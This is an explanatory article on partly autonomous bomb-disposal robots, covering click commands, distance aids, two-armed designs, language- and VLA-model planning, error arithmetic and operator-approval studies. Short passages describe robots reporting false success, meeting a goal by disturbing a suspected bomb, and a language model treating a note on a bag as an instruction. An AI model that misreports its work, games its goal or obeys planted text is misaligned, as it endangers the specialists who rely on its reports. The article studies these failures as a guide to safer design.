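The Autonomous Solutions team built three commands on top of this. With one of them, "click and go", which they demonstrated on a PackBot, the operator drives up to the object as usual and captures a 3D model of the area. The operator then clicks on a point and presses a "go to" button, and the gripper moves there by itself.

"Click and grasp" adds a basic grasp planner, which has to choose the gripper's angle as well as its position. An arm needs at least six joints to put a gripper at any position and angle within reach. PackBot's arm has five, so for some grasps the body would have to turn too. The team was working on this problem with a separate research vehicle that could drive in any direction. It used three movements of the vehicle and three of the arm to control the tool.

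"Drag for wire" automates the search described earlier as one of the riskiest movements in the job. The operator marks two points on the ground and the robot drags its gripper between them, so the operator can watch the video for a caught wire or a shifting object without having to steer. But an operator who is only watching has to notice a problem and then stop the robot, whereas one with a hand on the joystick can ease off at the first twitch. The path also depends on the modelled height of the ground. If the model is 2 cm too high, the gripper may pass over a wire lying on the surface, and if it is 2 cm too low, the gripper digs into the ground.

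The team mounted a stereo camera on a TALON with a quick-release bracket and showed the 3D model in one quarter of the existing screen, replacing a camera picture. The operator could view the robot and its target from any angle, including from the side, where there was no real camera.

Johnston and colleagues say that operators using fly-the-gripper control rarely needed to move joints one by one. They give no success rates, times or positioning errors for any of the commands, nor do they compare click commands with joystick control by a skilled operator. Their paper shows that these commands could run on disposal robots by about 2008, but not that they worked often enough to trust near a device.

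### Clicking to drive

Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) applied the same idea to driving. NREC's *EOD Robot Operator Assist* describes a Navy-funded project in which the operator selects a target on a touch screen, and the robot plans a route and drives there. A small laser scanner on the front tilts up and down to detect obstacles, while a ring of cameras gives the operator a full view around the robot. The operator can take control at any point.

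Driving tolerates much larger errors than grasping, because a robot that stops 20 cm from its target can usually still see the object. NREC says its system also frees operators to concentrate on reconnaissance, but it reports no trial results, so there is no measure of how much attention click-to-drive saved or how often operators had to step in.

### When the robot reaches for the wrong place

An error in distance may not show in the image the operator clicked on. If the model has a gap where a metal case should be, the line from the camera through the clicked point passes through the gap and meets the wall behind. The robot's target is then on the wall, but its marker still appears on the case on the screen, because the case and the target both lie on that line. To see the error, the operator has to turn the 3D view or use a second camera.

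The table lists how this and other errors would typically look to an operator who has both live video and a 3D view.

| Error | What the robot does | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden surface | It plans a grasp without knowing the shape of the object's far side. | An empty area behind the object when the 3D view turns |
| Shiny or transparent surface | It may aim at a false point or at whatever lies behind. | A hole, a ragged patch or points floating behind the surface |
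| Out-of-date model | It reaches for the place where the object used to be. | The object in one place on the video and another in the 3D view |
| Pointing error | It reaches to one side. | The gripper on target in the 3D view but beside the object on the video |
| Slipping grasp | It carries on as if it held the object. | Fingers closing too far, or the object turning or staying behind |
| Wire too thin to detect | It plans a path straight through the wire. | Clear space in the 3D view, and at best a faint line on the video |

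These are errors of geometry, and a robot can also reach accurately for an object it has misidentified.

A camera knocked 1° out of line shifts the target by 3 × tan 1° metres, or about 5 cm, on an upright surface 3 m away. The error can be much larger on the floor because the line of sight meets it at a shallow angle. With the camera 1 m up, a line that should land 3 m ahead lands about 18 cm further on if it is 1° too high. Clicking on the upright front of an object, instead of on the floor beside it, avoids most of this extra error. Moving closer also helps, since a 1° error shifts the target by less than 2 cm on an upright surface 1 m away.

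*Recent Enhancements to Mobile Bimanual Robotic Teleoperation* (Tunstel, Wolfe and colleagues, 2013) reports that the arm can also introduce error. In two prototype disposal robots, slack in the gears and errors in the sensors and motors made the arm's estimated position drift from its true position. An experienced operator can correct for this by eye, but a robot following a click relies on the estimate, so the same arm may need better calibration for supervised autonomy than for teleoperation.

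Suppose the camera error is 5 cm, a 1° error at the shoulder moves the end of a 0.9 m arm by 1.6 cm, and the robot has slipped 3 cm on gravel since capturing the model. If all three errors are in the same direction, the gripper ends up almost 10 cm from where the operator wanted it. Click and go therefore makes more sense for approaching a suspicious object than for touching it. A robot with these errors should stop more than 10 cm short of the object and either capture a new model or let the operator finish the reach.

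Thin wires are hard to model even when everything is well calibrated, so an empty patch in the 3D view is not evidence that no wire is there. A laser scanner that takes a reading every quarter of a degree has gaps of almost 9 mm between readings at a distance of 2 m, and a 1 mm wire can easily fall between them. A high-definition camera with a 60° field of view has finer resolution, with each pixel covering about 1.2 mm at that distance, but the wire is still less than a pixel wide and may not be visible against gravel.

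Slips are easier to detect if the gripper measures the distance between its fingers. If the fingers should have stopped 3 cm apart on a rigid handle but have closed completely, the gripper is holding nothing. The measurement is less certain with a soft bag because the fabric squashes. A bag can also rotate in the gripper even when the grip still seems firm.

To help operators grasp objects hidden inside an enclosure, Tunstel and colleagues mounted a laser scanner, a camera and a light on the robot's hand. A headset showed the operator the camera's view beside the laser's outline of the object. The sensors can't detect much until the hand enters the space, so the first part of the reach remains uncertain.

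### Cheaper ways to judge distance

Operators have long improvised ways to judge how close the gripper is. US Air Force technicians sometimes attach zip ties to it for this purpose, according to Broughton (2025) in *From Capstone to Combat Readiness*. An NREC module described in *3D Visualization for EOD Robots* replaces the camera at the end of the arm with one that has a range finder, and shows the distance on the live video.

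The US Air Force Research Laboratory has backed a simpler device, which Daniel Trombone designed for a university project while he was a disposal technician. He built the first version in his garage with hobby parts and fixed it to a robot with clamps and tape. *New system seeks to upgrade explosive ordnance disposal robots, aid technicians* (Dunn, 2024) describes a system of infrared sensors and LED lights, and reports Trombone's view that it is cheaper than stereo cameras and easier to repair in the field.

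*Robotic with depth finding capability and method of using* (2026), a patent granted in March, probably covers the same device. It is designed for grippers whose fingertips move forwards as they close. On the Andros F6A robot in the patent, the tips move from 12 cm to 25.3 cm ahead of a distance sensor. Another sensor measures the gap between the fingers, and a small processor uses that gap to look up how far forward the tips are. The processor subtracts this figure from the distance to the object and sets the colour of a light in the camera's view. Green means more than 30 cm to go, yellow 15 to 30 cm, and red less than 15 cm. Flashing red means the tips are level with the front of the object.

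For instance, if the object is 40 cm from the sensor, an open gripper has 28 cm of clearance and the light is yellow. Closing the gripper reduces the clearance to 14.7 cm and turns the light red, although neither the arm nor the robot has moved. An operator watching flat video could easily miss that change.

The device keeps the operator in control and needs no 3D model. But it measures distance in only one direction, and its infrared sensor relies on a reflection from the object, so awkward surfaces could affect it too. The lookup table covers only the gripper's own movement, so the processor must also allow for any movement of the arm relative to the distance sensor.

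By August 2025 the developers had found an engineering firm to prepare the system for manufacture, and Broughton described it as poised for adoption across Air Force disposal units. Trombone's stated aim is for technicians to approach fewer devices on foot. Neither Air Force account includes trial figures, so there is no public measure of how much the lights improve accuracy or whether they spare technicians any of those approaches.

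### Working with two arms

Some jobs, such as unzipping a bag, need two hands, and better depth perception does not help with them. DSIAC's *Two Arms are Better Than One* points out that a one-armed robot has to force the bag open, which could destroy evidence or endanger people. The US Army has wanted two-armed robots for years. In Army News Service's *Two-armed robots may someday save Soldiers' lives* (2016), an officer said he was looking for one to put into a formal purchasing programme.

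With two arms, the software has more joints to control but also more freedom in how it moves them. Tunstel and colleagues' prototypes had two seven-jointed arms on a three-jointed torso, making 17 joints without the hands. Specifying the position and angle of both hands takes 12 numbers, so the Jacobian has 12 rows and 17 columns, and there are at least five independent ways to move the joints without moving either hand. The software used this freedom to keep the head camera steady, keep the joints away from their limits and reduce the load on the motors. The operator controlled the hands while the robot moved its torso automatically.

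Making a robot copy the operator's arm movements can be tiring, even though it seems like a natural way to control it. Klamt, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Supervised Autonomous Locomotion and Manipulation for Disaster Response with a Centaur-like Robot*, report that hand-held motion trackers on an earlier two-armed robot imposed a high mental load because the copying was imprecise and gave no feedback. Their newer robot offered a range of controls, from moving single joints to ordering the robot to pick up a tool by itself. These results apply only partly to bomb disposal, because a robot that drops a bomb, unlike one that drops a power drill, may not be able to try again.

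Touch feedback may help with the strain. *ModPack* (Citron, Zbizika and colleagues, 2026) describes a backpack-mounted controller with two small arms that the operator moves and the robot copies. In a box-carrying task, force feedback through these arms helped the operator coordinate both hands and avoid squeezing too hard. The team tested the controller on two kinds of robot, neither in bomb disposal.

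Two-armed disposal hardware is still mostly in development. A US–Israeli project in 2019 added a small second arm, with its own camera and laser pointer, to an Andros robot. Homeland Security Today's *U.S.-Israeli Robot Accessory Arm Provides Enhanced Capabilities and Precise Manipulation* reports that technicians found work much quicker when the robot could change tools beside the device, but gives no times. In May 2025, L3Harris and two partners announced a two-armed attachment for medium and large robots, controlled through L3Harris' haptic handgrips. The company says that this control system cuts workload and task time by 20%, citing a study with the US Army Research Lab and other data. The figure does not measure the benefit of a second arm, and the company does not say what tasks it measured or how many operators took part.

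Jiayi Intelligence, a Shanghai company that already sells bomb-disposal robots, has gone furthest towards automating the task. According to City News Service's *Robot Targets Hazardous Jobs, Emergency Response*, the company showed a two-armed robot unzipping a bag by itself, with nothing added to the zip to make it easier to grip. Jiayi says its software combines touch and 3D sensing, checks each stage and corrects the movement if the grip slips or the zip catches. A click and a single 3D snapshot cannot deal with these failures, so the demonstration is a real advance if the robot can repeat it. The report gives no success rate. With a suspicious bag, the number of slips would matter as much as the number of bags opened, because even a slip that the robot corrects tugs at the contents.

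## Giving the robot a goal and letting it plan

A click gives the robot a target point, but a mission-level command such as "inspect the bag in the second room and report" requires the software to find the room, identify the bag, choose viewpoints and decide when the inspection is complete. If the software makes a mistake early on, it may send the operator clear photographs of the wrong bag.

Giving the robot a goal is appealing because the operator can send a sentence and get back a few pictures instead of steering by continuous video. *ScoutBot* (2018) describes an early system for talking to a simulated scouting robot. The developers wanted the system to work over poor radio links and without the operator's full attention.

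### From a sentence to a report

Suppose the robot is at the entrance to two offices, one behind the other, with both doors open. The second office has a rucksack under a desk and a laptop bag on a chair.

The chain starts with grounding, which means linking the words in the command to particular objects and places. *Towards Automated Sample Collection and Return in Extreme Underwater Environments* (2021), about robot arms on undersea vehicles, describes this as matching words to entries in the robot's model of its surroundings and possible actions. The software estimates how likely each set of matches is and picks the most likely one. Two bags give four possible sets (neither, the rucksack, the laptop bag or both), and each extra bag doubles the number. The grammar of the sentence narrows the search, since "in the second room" rules out any bag in the first. At Kolumbo, an underwater volcano,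 the researchers used plain-language commands to make the arm plan a path to a sample and then follow it, though choosing the wrong sample would have been far less serious than choosing the wrong bag in bomb disposal.

In the office, "the bag" could mean either of two objects. *RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025) describes software that looks for this kind of problem before the robot acts. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, links the words in the command to objects, writes questions about anything that might prevent the action, and calls separate tools to answer them. It reports the command as ambiguous if several objects fit, and the action as infeasible if none fits or the robot would have to do something else first. In a simulated household, this worked better than fixed lists of checks or a full description of the scene. In the office, such a system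 should ask which bag to inspect, and the operator could answer with a click.

Counting rooms is difficult because a picture of an office does not show whether it is the first or the second. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of AI models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, find that most of these models use only current observations. Such a model might recognise a rucksack but could not count the rooms the robot had passed. A robot that builds a map can number them, as long as it and the operator count from the same door. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes SayPlan, a system that plans on a 3D map of this kind and makes a new plan if a step proves infeasible.

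With the rucksack as its target, the planner can work backwards from the report it has to produce. The report requires photographs, the photographs require a clear view, and the robot has to be in the second room to get one. Reversing this order gives a list of steps, each with a result the robot can check.

| Step | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the first doorway | Position on the map | Plan another route |
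| 2. Go through it | The map shows the robot in room 1 | Back out and line up again |
| 3. Drive to the second doorway | Position on the map | Plan another route |
| 4. Go through it | The map shows the robot in room 2 | Back out and line up again |
| 5. Scan the room | No large areas remain unseen | Scan from another spot |
| 6. Pick out the bag | Exactly one object matches | Ask the operator |
| 7. Drive to a viewing point | The bag is 1.5 m away and in clear view | Try another viewing point |
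| 8. Photograph the front | The bag is sharp and fills the frame | Take the picture again |
| 9. Photograph the sides | Each side is visible | Try another angle, or list the hidden sides |
| 10. Send the report | The control station confirms receipt | Send it again |

Each check compares what the sensors should show after a step with what they do show. A good check uses information that the robot didn't use to control the movement. If the robot measures its progress by counting the turns of its tracks and the tracks slip on a rug, the count will put it at the doorway before it gets there. A laser scan of the walls will show its actual position.

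It is reasonable for the robot to try again when the failed attempt changed nothing, as with a blurred photograph. If it has bumped the bag, it should stop and call the operator. The software also needs a limit on time or attempts, or it may keep repeating a hopeless step. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues set their system to give up on a question after 20 seconds.

### Three ways to build the chain

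Engineers can write the whole chain by hand, programming skills such as driving to a doorway or taking a photograph, and the conditions for switching between them. One common layout is a behaviour tree, in which some branches run their steps in order and stop at the first failure, while others try alternatives until one works. For example, the branch for viewing the rucksack might try the left side, then the right, then call the operator. A supervisor can read every branch before the call-out and see on screen which one is running. But the tree covers only the situations its engineers thought of, so it may have no branch for a rucksack hanging behind the door.

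A language model can handle more varied requests by putting the skills in order itself. It receives the operator's command, a list of approved skills and the objects on the robot's map, and writes a plan such as "go to room 2, look at the rucksack, send the pictures". Because language models sometimes invent things, an ordinary program then rejects any skill that is not on the list. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues built software that warns the model when it calls a tool that does not exist. The software also warns the model when it gives a final answer before the tools have returned their results, because it may have made those results up.

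An approved list limits which actions the robot can take, but not which objects it acts on. A skill for pushing clutter aside may be useful in a corridor and disastrous if the planner uses it on the rucksack, so each skill needs its own limits on where the robot may use it and on which objects. These limits matter even more for models that write their own software. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Hydrogen operate robot arms by planning the task, then writing and running control code, according to Kadam and Parsa, who found no published details of the method. An operator behind a cordon cannot properly review a page of new code, so a disposal robot should let such code call only approved skills.

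A vision-language-action (VLA) model does not need a list of ready-made skills. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that takes in images and a written instruction and directly generates control commands. The definition excludes models that only select from ready-made skills. Most VLA models for robot arms produce a short sequence of movements, then take in new images. Developers train them largely on recorded demonstrations, so they don't have to program a separate skill for every zip or handle. Kadam and Parsa report that, on one humanoid robot, a VLA model averaged 78% success, compared with 64% for a system built from separate modules. But π0, a VLA model from the American company Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, and a developer would probably struggle to find thousands of hours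 of recorded bomb disposal.

With a plain VLA model, the supervisor can see the input images and the arm's movements, but no plan connecting them. Some designs add a visible plan: Hi Robot writes its subtasks in words, HAMSTER predicts the gripper's path across the image, and MolmoAct produces a path that a person can edit. A visible path makes an error easier to spot but does not prevent it. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a simulated test of altered hardware, MolmoAct's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 87% to under 1% when the camera's angle or position changed.

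| Design | What the supervisor can inspect beforehand | What the supervisor can follow | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted skills | Every skill, condition and branch | The active branch and the result of each check | How the script will cope with a situation nobody foresaw |
| Language model with approved skills | The written plan, the chosen objects and the limits on each skill | The current skill and the result of each check | Why the model chose that plan |
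| VLA model | The command and the images, plus subtasks or a path in some designs | The movement itself | How the model got from the words to the movement |

A language model restricted to a few approved skills seems the most practical choice for "inspect and report", because the task involves only driving and looking. The operator can word the request freely and still read the plan. Vision-language-action (VLA) control is more useful for handles and zips, where scripts work poorly, but unzipping a suspicious bag fails the force test.

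### Success rates when conditions change

Most tests of VLA models use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, and the best models now complete about 98% of them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models after changing one condition at a time, such as the camera view, the arm's starting pose, the lighting or the wording of the command. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models under a wider range of disturbances, including dropped movements and distracting objects. In its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), which covers 44 simulated tasks, the robot company X Square Robot instead adjusted the simulation to match real robots. The simulated scores tracked real ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84.

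Tests on real robots are rarer and usually small. They often have fewer than 15 runs each, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). *MambaAct* (2026) compares a new model with π0.5, a successor to π0, on two real tasks (pouring nuts and placing tubes).

| Test | Model | Success in familiar conditions | Success in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
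| Fei and colleagues, simulated | π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% with a different camera view, 6.6% with a different starting pose |
| *LIBERO-MOR*, simulated | CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% across all disturbances |
| *X2Real Technical Report*, simulated | Best of four models | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| *MambaAct*, real nut pouring | π0.5 | 100% | 86.5% |
| *MambaAct*, real nut pouring | MambaAct | 100% | 95.2% |
| *MambaAct*, real tube placing | π0.5 | 100% | 76.9% |
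| *MambaAct*, real tube placing | MambaAct | 100% | 82.7% |

None of these tests involved bomb disposal. The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and the size of the changes differ. The real-robot results are encouraging, but they cover two narrow jobs.

In the *LIBERO-Plus* tests, changes to the camera angle and the robot's starting position lowered success rates most. A disposal robot cannot avoid these changes, because it parks in a slightly different place every time and so sees each bag from a new angle and begins each reach from a new position. Kadam and Parsa report that in another simulated test, LIBERO-PRO, moving the objects slightly cut two models' success rates from above 90% to zero. A camera on the robot's wrist helps. When Fei and colleagues changed the outside camera's view, a model that also had a wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8%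 for a version without one. Many disposal robots already have a camera on the arm.

Separating the language from the movement solves only part of the problem. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system in which a planner reduces the command to a skill and an object before the movement model receives it. Rewording the command did not lower the system's success rate, but moving the camera cut it from 88.6% to 9.8%. Unfamiliar objects are also difficult, and an IED is unfamiliar almost by definition. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that every version of Google's robot-control models tested on real robots had low success with unfamiliar objects.

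Work on actual disposal tasks is older and less ambitious. At MIT, Julie Shah's team built a research robot for bomb disposal that let a person specify where to drive and how to angle the gripper, while the software worked out the joint movements. Shah told Clearpath Robotics, which made the vehicle, that it was quite hard to get a robot to understand shapes and how to grasp them, so the person did this instead. NASA's humanoid Valkyrie completed tasks relevant to IEDs, but *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) concludes that urgent jobs would need faster operation and more onboard autonomy.

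### Project GARA: finding munitions from the air

The British Army has used drones to test the recognition step by itself under Project GARA (Ground Area Reconnaissance and Assurance). A notice for a £300,000 contract describes the project as meeting an urgent need to deal with mines and IEDs "at pace" (Contracts Finder, 2023). Also in 2023, the UK took drone-mounted sensors to a two-week NATO trial, where they "performed well", according to Defence Online (2023).

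The larger trial took place over several weeks in early 2026 with 33 Engineer Regiment, an Army bomb-disposal and search unit, at Carver Barracks in Essex. According to the UK government's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, the team placed dozens of replica mines and munitions on varied ground. Small drones flew over them and sent sensor data to Army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the munitions.

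New Atlas' *AI-powered drones make mine clearing faster and safer* lists the sensors as ordinary and thermal cameras, long-wave infrared, and magnetometers, which detect disturbances that some metals cause in the magnetic field. Combining them makes sense because some mines contain very little metal and others are buried out of a camera's sight. The drones only searched for mines, and Army Recognition's *British Army tests AI drone for landmine detection* describes the system as a way to survey ground and rank suspect points before specialists go in to confirm them.

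The team retrained the recognition software to find new types of munition and work in different surroundings. According to New Atlas, an operator who notices an unfamiliar threat can upload an image of it to update the models. Retraining usually means labelling examples of the new item, continuing the training with a mixture of new and old examples, and testing the result on images the model has not seen. The old examples are important because a model trained only on a new mine can get worse at recognising earlier ones.

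The government calls the retraining rapid but does not say how long it took. For comparison, ANVIL, a separate British project for finding military targets, can adapt to new targets within 24 hours, according to the UK government's *Developing drone technology for future warfare*.

The UK government published no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of missed munitions. It did not give separate results for buried and visible items or for metal and plastic ones, say how much retraining improved the models, or publish a comparison with operators working without AI. New Atlas says the technical details are classified, which may explain some of these gaps. Further trials were due in 2026 to guide a purchase, and a buyer would need all of this information.

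### Ten munitions among a thousand objects

Software that detects most munitions can produce mostly false alarms, because munitions are rare among the objects a drone sees. Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects, 10 of which are munitions, and that it detects 95% of the munitions and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else. On average, it finds 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 munitions and raises 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false alarms, so only about 16% of its 59 alerts are real.

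Checking 59 alerts is far less work than checking 1,000 objects, so the software is still useful. But it misses one munition in twenty. If the misses are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten munitions is among the 941 objects without an alert, which is too high to declare the ground clear.

Developers can make the software more sensitive, but with 99% detection and 20% false alarms, it would raise about 208 alerts. Adding an equally good second sensor with independent errors might be better. If an alert from either sensor counts, the pair detects 99.75% of munitions and raises about 106 alerts. If an alert counts only when both sensors raise it, there are only about 12 alerts, but the pair misses almost one munition in ten. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, mud over a plastic mine could hide it from the camera, while the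 magnetometer would have little metal to detect.

### Ten steps at 95% each

Errors also build up along the chain of actions. If each of the ten steps in the office plan succeeds 95% of the time, and no step's result affects another's, the whole plan succeeds 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the time. If the robot can safely retry each step once, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The plan then succeeds 0.9975¹⁰, or 97.5%, of the time.

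That calculation treats the retry as independent of the first attempt, but the cause of a failure often remains. If poor light spoiled one photograph, it will probably spoil the next. If retries work only half the time, the plan's success rate drops to 78%. Failures can also cluster, as when one dark room ruins several steps in the same run. More than 60% of runs might then succeed without retries, but retries would save fewer of the runs that had failures.

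The 97.5% figure also depends on the robot detecting every failure. If retries work 95% of the time but the robot detects only four failures in five, the plan succeeds 89% of the time. In most of the other runs, the robot fails at a step and carries on as if it had succeeded. Better failure detection can therefore help as much as better movement.

Steps that touch the device, such as opening the rucksack rather than photographing it, may allow no retry. If two of ten steps touch the device and get only one attempt each, while the other eight can be retried once, the plan succeeds 88% of the time. The two contact steps together succeed only 90% of the time, so better driving would hardly improve the plan's chances.

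### Wrong bags, side effects and false reports

A model may reach for a familiar object instead of the one the operator named. Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. In tests like this, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. When the researchers left the instruction blank, one model did about as well as before on one set of tasks, apparently because it had learned which movement went with which scene.

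Other models are too sensitive to wording. In an example from *RobustVLA* (2025), a model misidentified the target position or confused the objects when "put the cup next to the plate" was changed to "gently place the cup by the side of the dish". Outlining the chosen bag on the operator's video would expose both kinds of mistake.

The robot may also find the right bag but meet the goal in an unwanted way. For example, its instructions might define a complete inspection as clear photographs of all four sides, when one side of the rucksack faces the wall. Turning the rucksack round would satisfy that definition but disturb a possible bomb. The mistake is in the goal, which should have been to photograph every side visible without touching the rucksack and list the rest.

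A human colleague would know without being told to leave the rucksack alone and to avoid driving over a coat on the floor. A language model may supply many such constraints from general knowledge, but its plan can still break one that the operator never stated. A separate program should therefore enforce the most important rules by blocking any movement that would break them, whichever planner produced it. One rule might keep the robot at least a metre from the rucksack. However, this program probably relies on the same world model as the planner. If the planner has mistaken the laptop bag for the rucksack, the program will keep the robot away from the laptop bag, and the robot could back into the rucksack. Protecting every unidentified object would prevent this, but might leave the robot nowhere to drive in a cluttered room.

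False reports of success are especially dangerous because a specialist may act on them. "No wires visible" could mean that the robot had a clear view and saw none, or that the picture was too dark to show any. The report should include the photographs, the distance and a list of the sides the robot could not see. If a language model writes the report, it should work from the recorded checks rather than the plan, because the plan includes photographs the robot may have failed to take.

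Confidence scores are unreliable in unfamiliar scenes. Many recognition programs have to divide 100% among the categories they were trained on. Suppose a program is trained only on luggage, tools and munitions, and gives an object raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Luggage gets 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94%. Because the program has no "none of these" category, it can give the same 94% to an object unlike anything in its training.

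One remedy is conformal prediction. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues say an earlier system, KnowNo, used it to recognise when to ask a person for help. Developers run the planner on past cases with known answers and set a cut-off that the right answer passes in, say, 95% of them. If more than one of the planner's options passes in a new case, the robot asks for help. But the 95% rate holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, and someone disguising a bomb tries to make it different from past cases.

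Deliberate deception is also the main reason to be careful with the success rates above. Researchers chose those changes in lighting and camera position to represent ordinary variation, whereas an IED-maker can look for the one change that fools the software. A language model might also treat a note on the bag as an instruction, so the planner should accept orders only from the control station. Developers can search for such weaknesses themselves. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes how Google's researchers looked for unsafe behaviour in a video simulator and then reproduced some of it on real robots. A disposal team could do the same with replica devices disguised by someone who wants the robot to fail.

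## Checking and approving a plan before it runs

Because a bad plan does no harm until the robot moves, many systems show the operator each plan and wait for approval, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This works only if the operator can see the mistake in the preview, and previews don't show some of the most dangerous mistakes in bomb disposal.

### Propose, preview, approve, execute

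The cycle starts with the robot's latest scan of the scene. Planning software looks for a sequence of joint angles that brings the gripper to its goal without the arm passing through any surface in the world model. The control station then animates the movement using a virtual copy of the robot in the 3D scene. The operator can replay it from several sides before approving it, rejecting it or changing the goal. The robot moves only after approval, and then the software proposes the next step.

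For example, a robot might have to stand an X-ray panel on the floor behind a suitcase. The software proposes swinging the panel over the suitcase, because that path is the shortest and the model shows 5 cm of clearance. The operator sees that a slip would drop the panel on the suspected bomb, and asks for a route around the side.

The preview works well here because the flaw is in the path, which an animation shows best. It helps much less with some other questions.

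| What the operator wants to know | What an animated preview shows |
|---|---|
| Where will the elbow and gripper go? | The whole path, from any angle |
| Which object will the gripper reach for? | The object, if the model has it in the right place |
| Will the arm hit anything? | Contact with modelled surfaces only |
| How hard will the gripper press? | Nothing, if the animation shows only positions |
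| Will the object slide, tip or tear? | Nothing, unless the software also simulates the object's movement |
| Has anything moved since the last scan? | Nothing |

An approval can also go out of date. If the robot settles 2 cm into gravel while the operator is studying the animation, the approved path starts from the wrong place. The software can take a new scan just before moving and request approval again if the scene has changed by more than a set amount. Short plans also help, since less can change while they run, but the operator has to approve more of them.

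### The MIT experiment

Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, tested this cycle on 12 experienced operators of remote robots. Six of them, including three professional technicians, knew bomb disposal and were used to moving robots such as the PackBot and TALON joint by joint while watching flat video. The other six had operated MIT's humanoid robot in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest. Over two days, each person used four methods to control a two-armed robot without seeing it directly.

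| Method | What the operator did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Moved a small replica of the robot's arms, which the robot copied at once, while watching four cameras | The least time on average |
| Copying with a 3D view | Did the same with a live 3D scan added | Longer than copying alone on every task |
| Hand-set goals | Dragged virtual hands to a goal, then previewed and approved the robot's path | The most time on every task |
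| Suggested plans | Asked the robot for its next movement, then previewed and approved it | No significant difference from either copying method |

In the first task, the robot picked up a cylinder and put it in a container. In the second, it steadied a box by its handle with one hand and pulled a cylinder out with the other. In the third, it opened a cabinet by a rope handle, reached inside and pressed a button to turn on a light. The 12 participants completed each of the three tasks twice with each of the four methods, for a total of 288 runs. The order of the methods varied so that practice would not favour any one of them.

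The suggestions came from C-LEARN, software that can learn a task from a single human demonstration. It stores the task as a series of key positions, each with rules about where the robot's hand should be relative to the object. At each step, the robot calculated a path from its current position to the next key position. A participant who disliked a suggestion could set that goal manually, then return to the suggestions.

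With suggested plans, the robot bumped into the target less often than with any other method. It also accidentally moved the target less often than with either copying method, and operators had to repeat fewer grasps than with hand-set goals. Both groups reported less mental demand, effort and overall workload with suggested plans than with the other three methods. The article and its supplement give different significance levels for collisions with the target, perhaps because of a copying error, but the results are significant at the usual 5% level in both.

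The similar times matter because earlier studies of surgical robots had found direct control quicker but less accurate. With only 12 people, though, the study could have missed a real difference in speed.

When operators set goals by hand, the bomb-disposal group took about 1.7 times as long as the competition operators. With suggested plans, the two groups' times did not differ significantly. Familiarity probably explains much of the gap with hand-set goals, because the competition operators had already used the same software in the contest. The bomb-disposal group also moved the target by accident more often overall, and the researchers found no significant evidence that this difference depended on the method.

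This is encouraging evidence for suggested plans in bomb disposal, but the test was easy. The software had already learned the tasks, and the objects were familiar and started every trial in the same places. C-LEARN can adapt to new positions, but the experiment did not test this. There was no explosive hazard, and the protocol required two successful trials of each task, so the results do not show how often the system failed outright.

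The comparison with direct control is also incomplete because the replica arms were passive and, unlike the T7's haptic controller, could not push back on the operator's hands. An operator with this force feedback might have bumped the target less often.

The researchers planted no wrong suggestions, which is the biggest gap for judging approval. Participants could do well by approving almost everything, so the experiment measured how useful good suggestions are rather than how reliably people reject bad ones. A replication could move the objects between trials, add unfamiliar ones and include a few flawed plans, then count how many of the flawed plans operators approved. It could also compare experts with novices. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examines the related question of how expertise affects people's decisions to intervene.

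### Sharing the work at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the Robotics Challenge after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. It held trials in 2013 and finals in 2015, with tasks such as opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, operators could have controlled the robot joint by joint for every task, but that would have taken hours, and teams had less than 60 minutes for all eight tasks. DARPA also restricted the data link.

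Boston Engineering (2022) led a study of the operators at both events, including 20 of the 23 teams in the finals. Success did not depend on how much autonomy a team used. Simulating a movement before running it was the only interface technique the researchers compared that made a statistically significant difference. Among well-trained teams, those that simulated first were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks.

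That supports previews, but the teams also differed in their robots and skills. For instance, robots in a stable stance failed on 2% of their attempts at the door, compared with 20% for robots that could topple. Among teams with strong operating techniques, those that simulated first had more successes but also more incidents. That may be because they attempted more, but it is still a reason not to treat a preview as a safety device.

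Many teams divided the work between operator and robot in a way that suits previews. At the valve, an operator placed a virtual wheel over the real one in the 3D scan, and the software planned the hand's movements from it. The operator supplied the details that varied, such as the valve's position, and the robot used a movement the team had prepared. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, also found that balancing the abilities of operator and robot helped performance, as did showing combined sensor data from more than one viewpoint.

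Two of the teams went further and let operators share control with software that managed the sequence of actions. Romay (2016), the teams' own account of their system, reports that this made manipulation faster and the team more reliable, and that operators could adjust the robot's autonomy as they worked.

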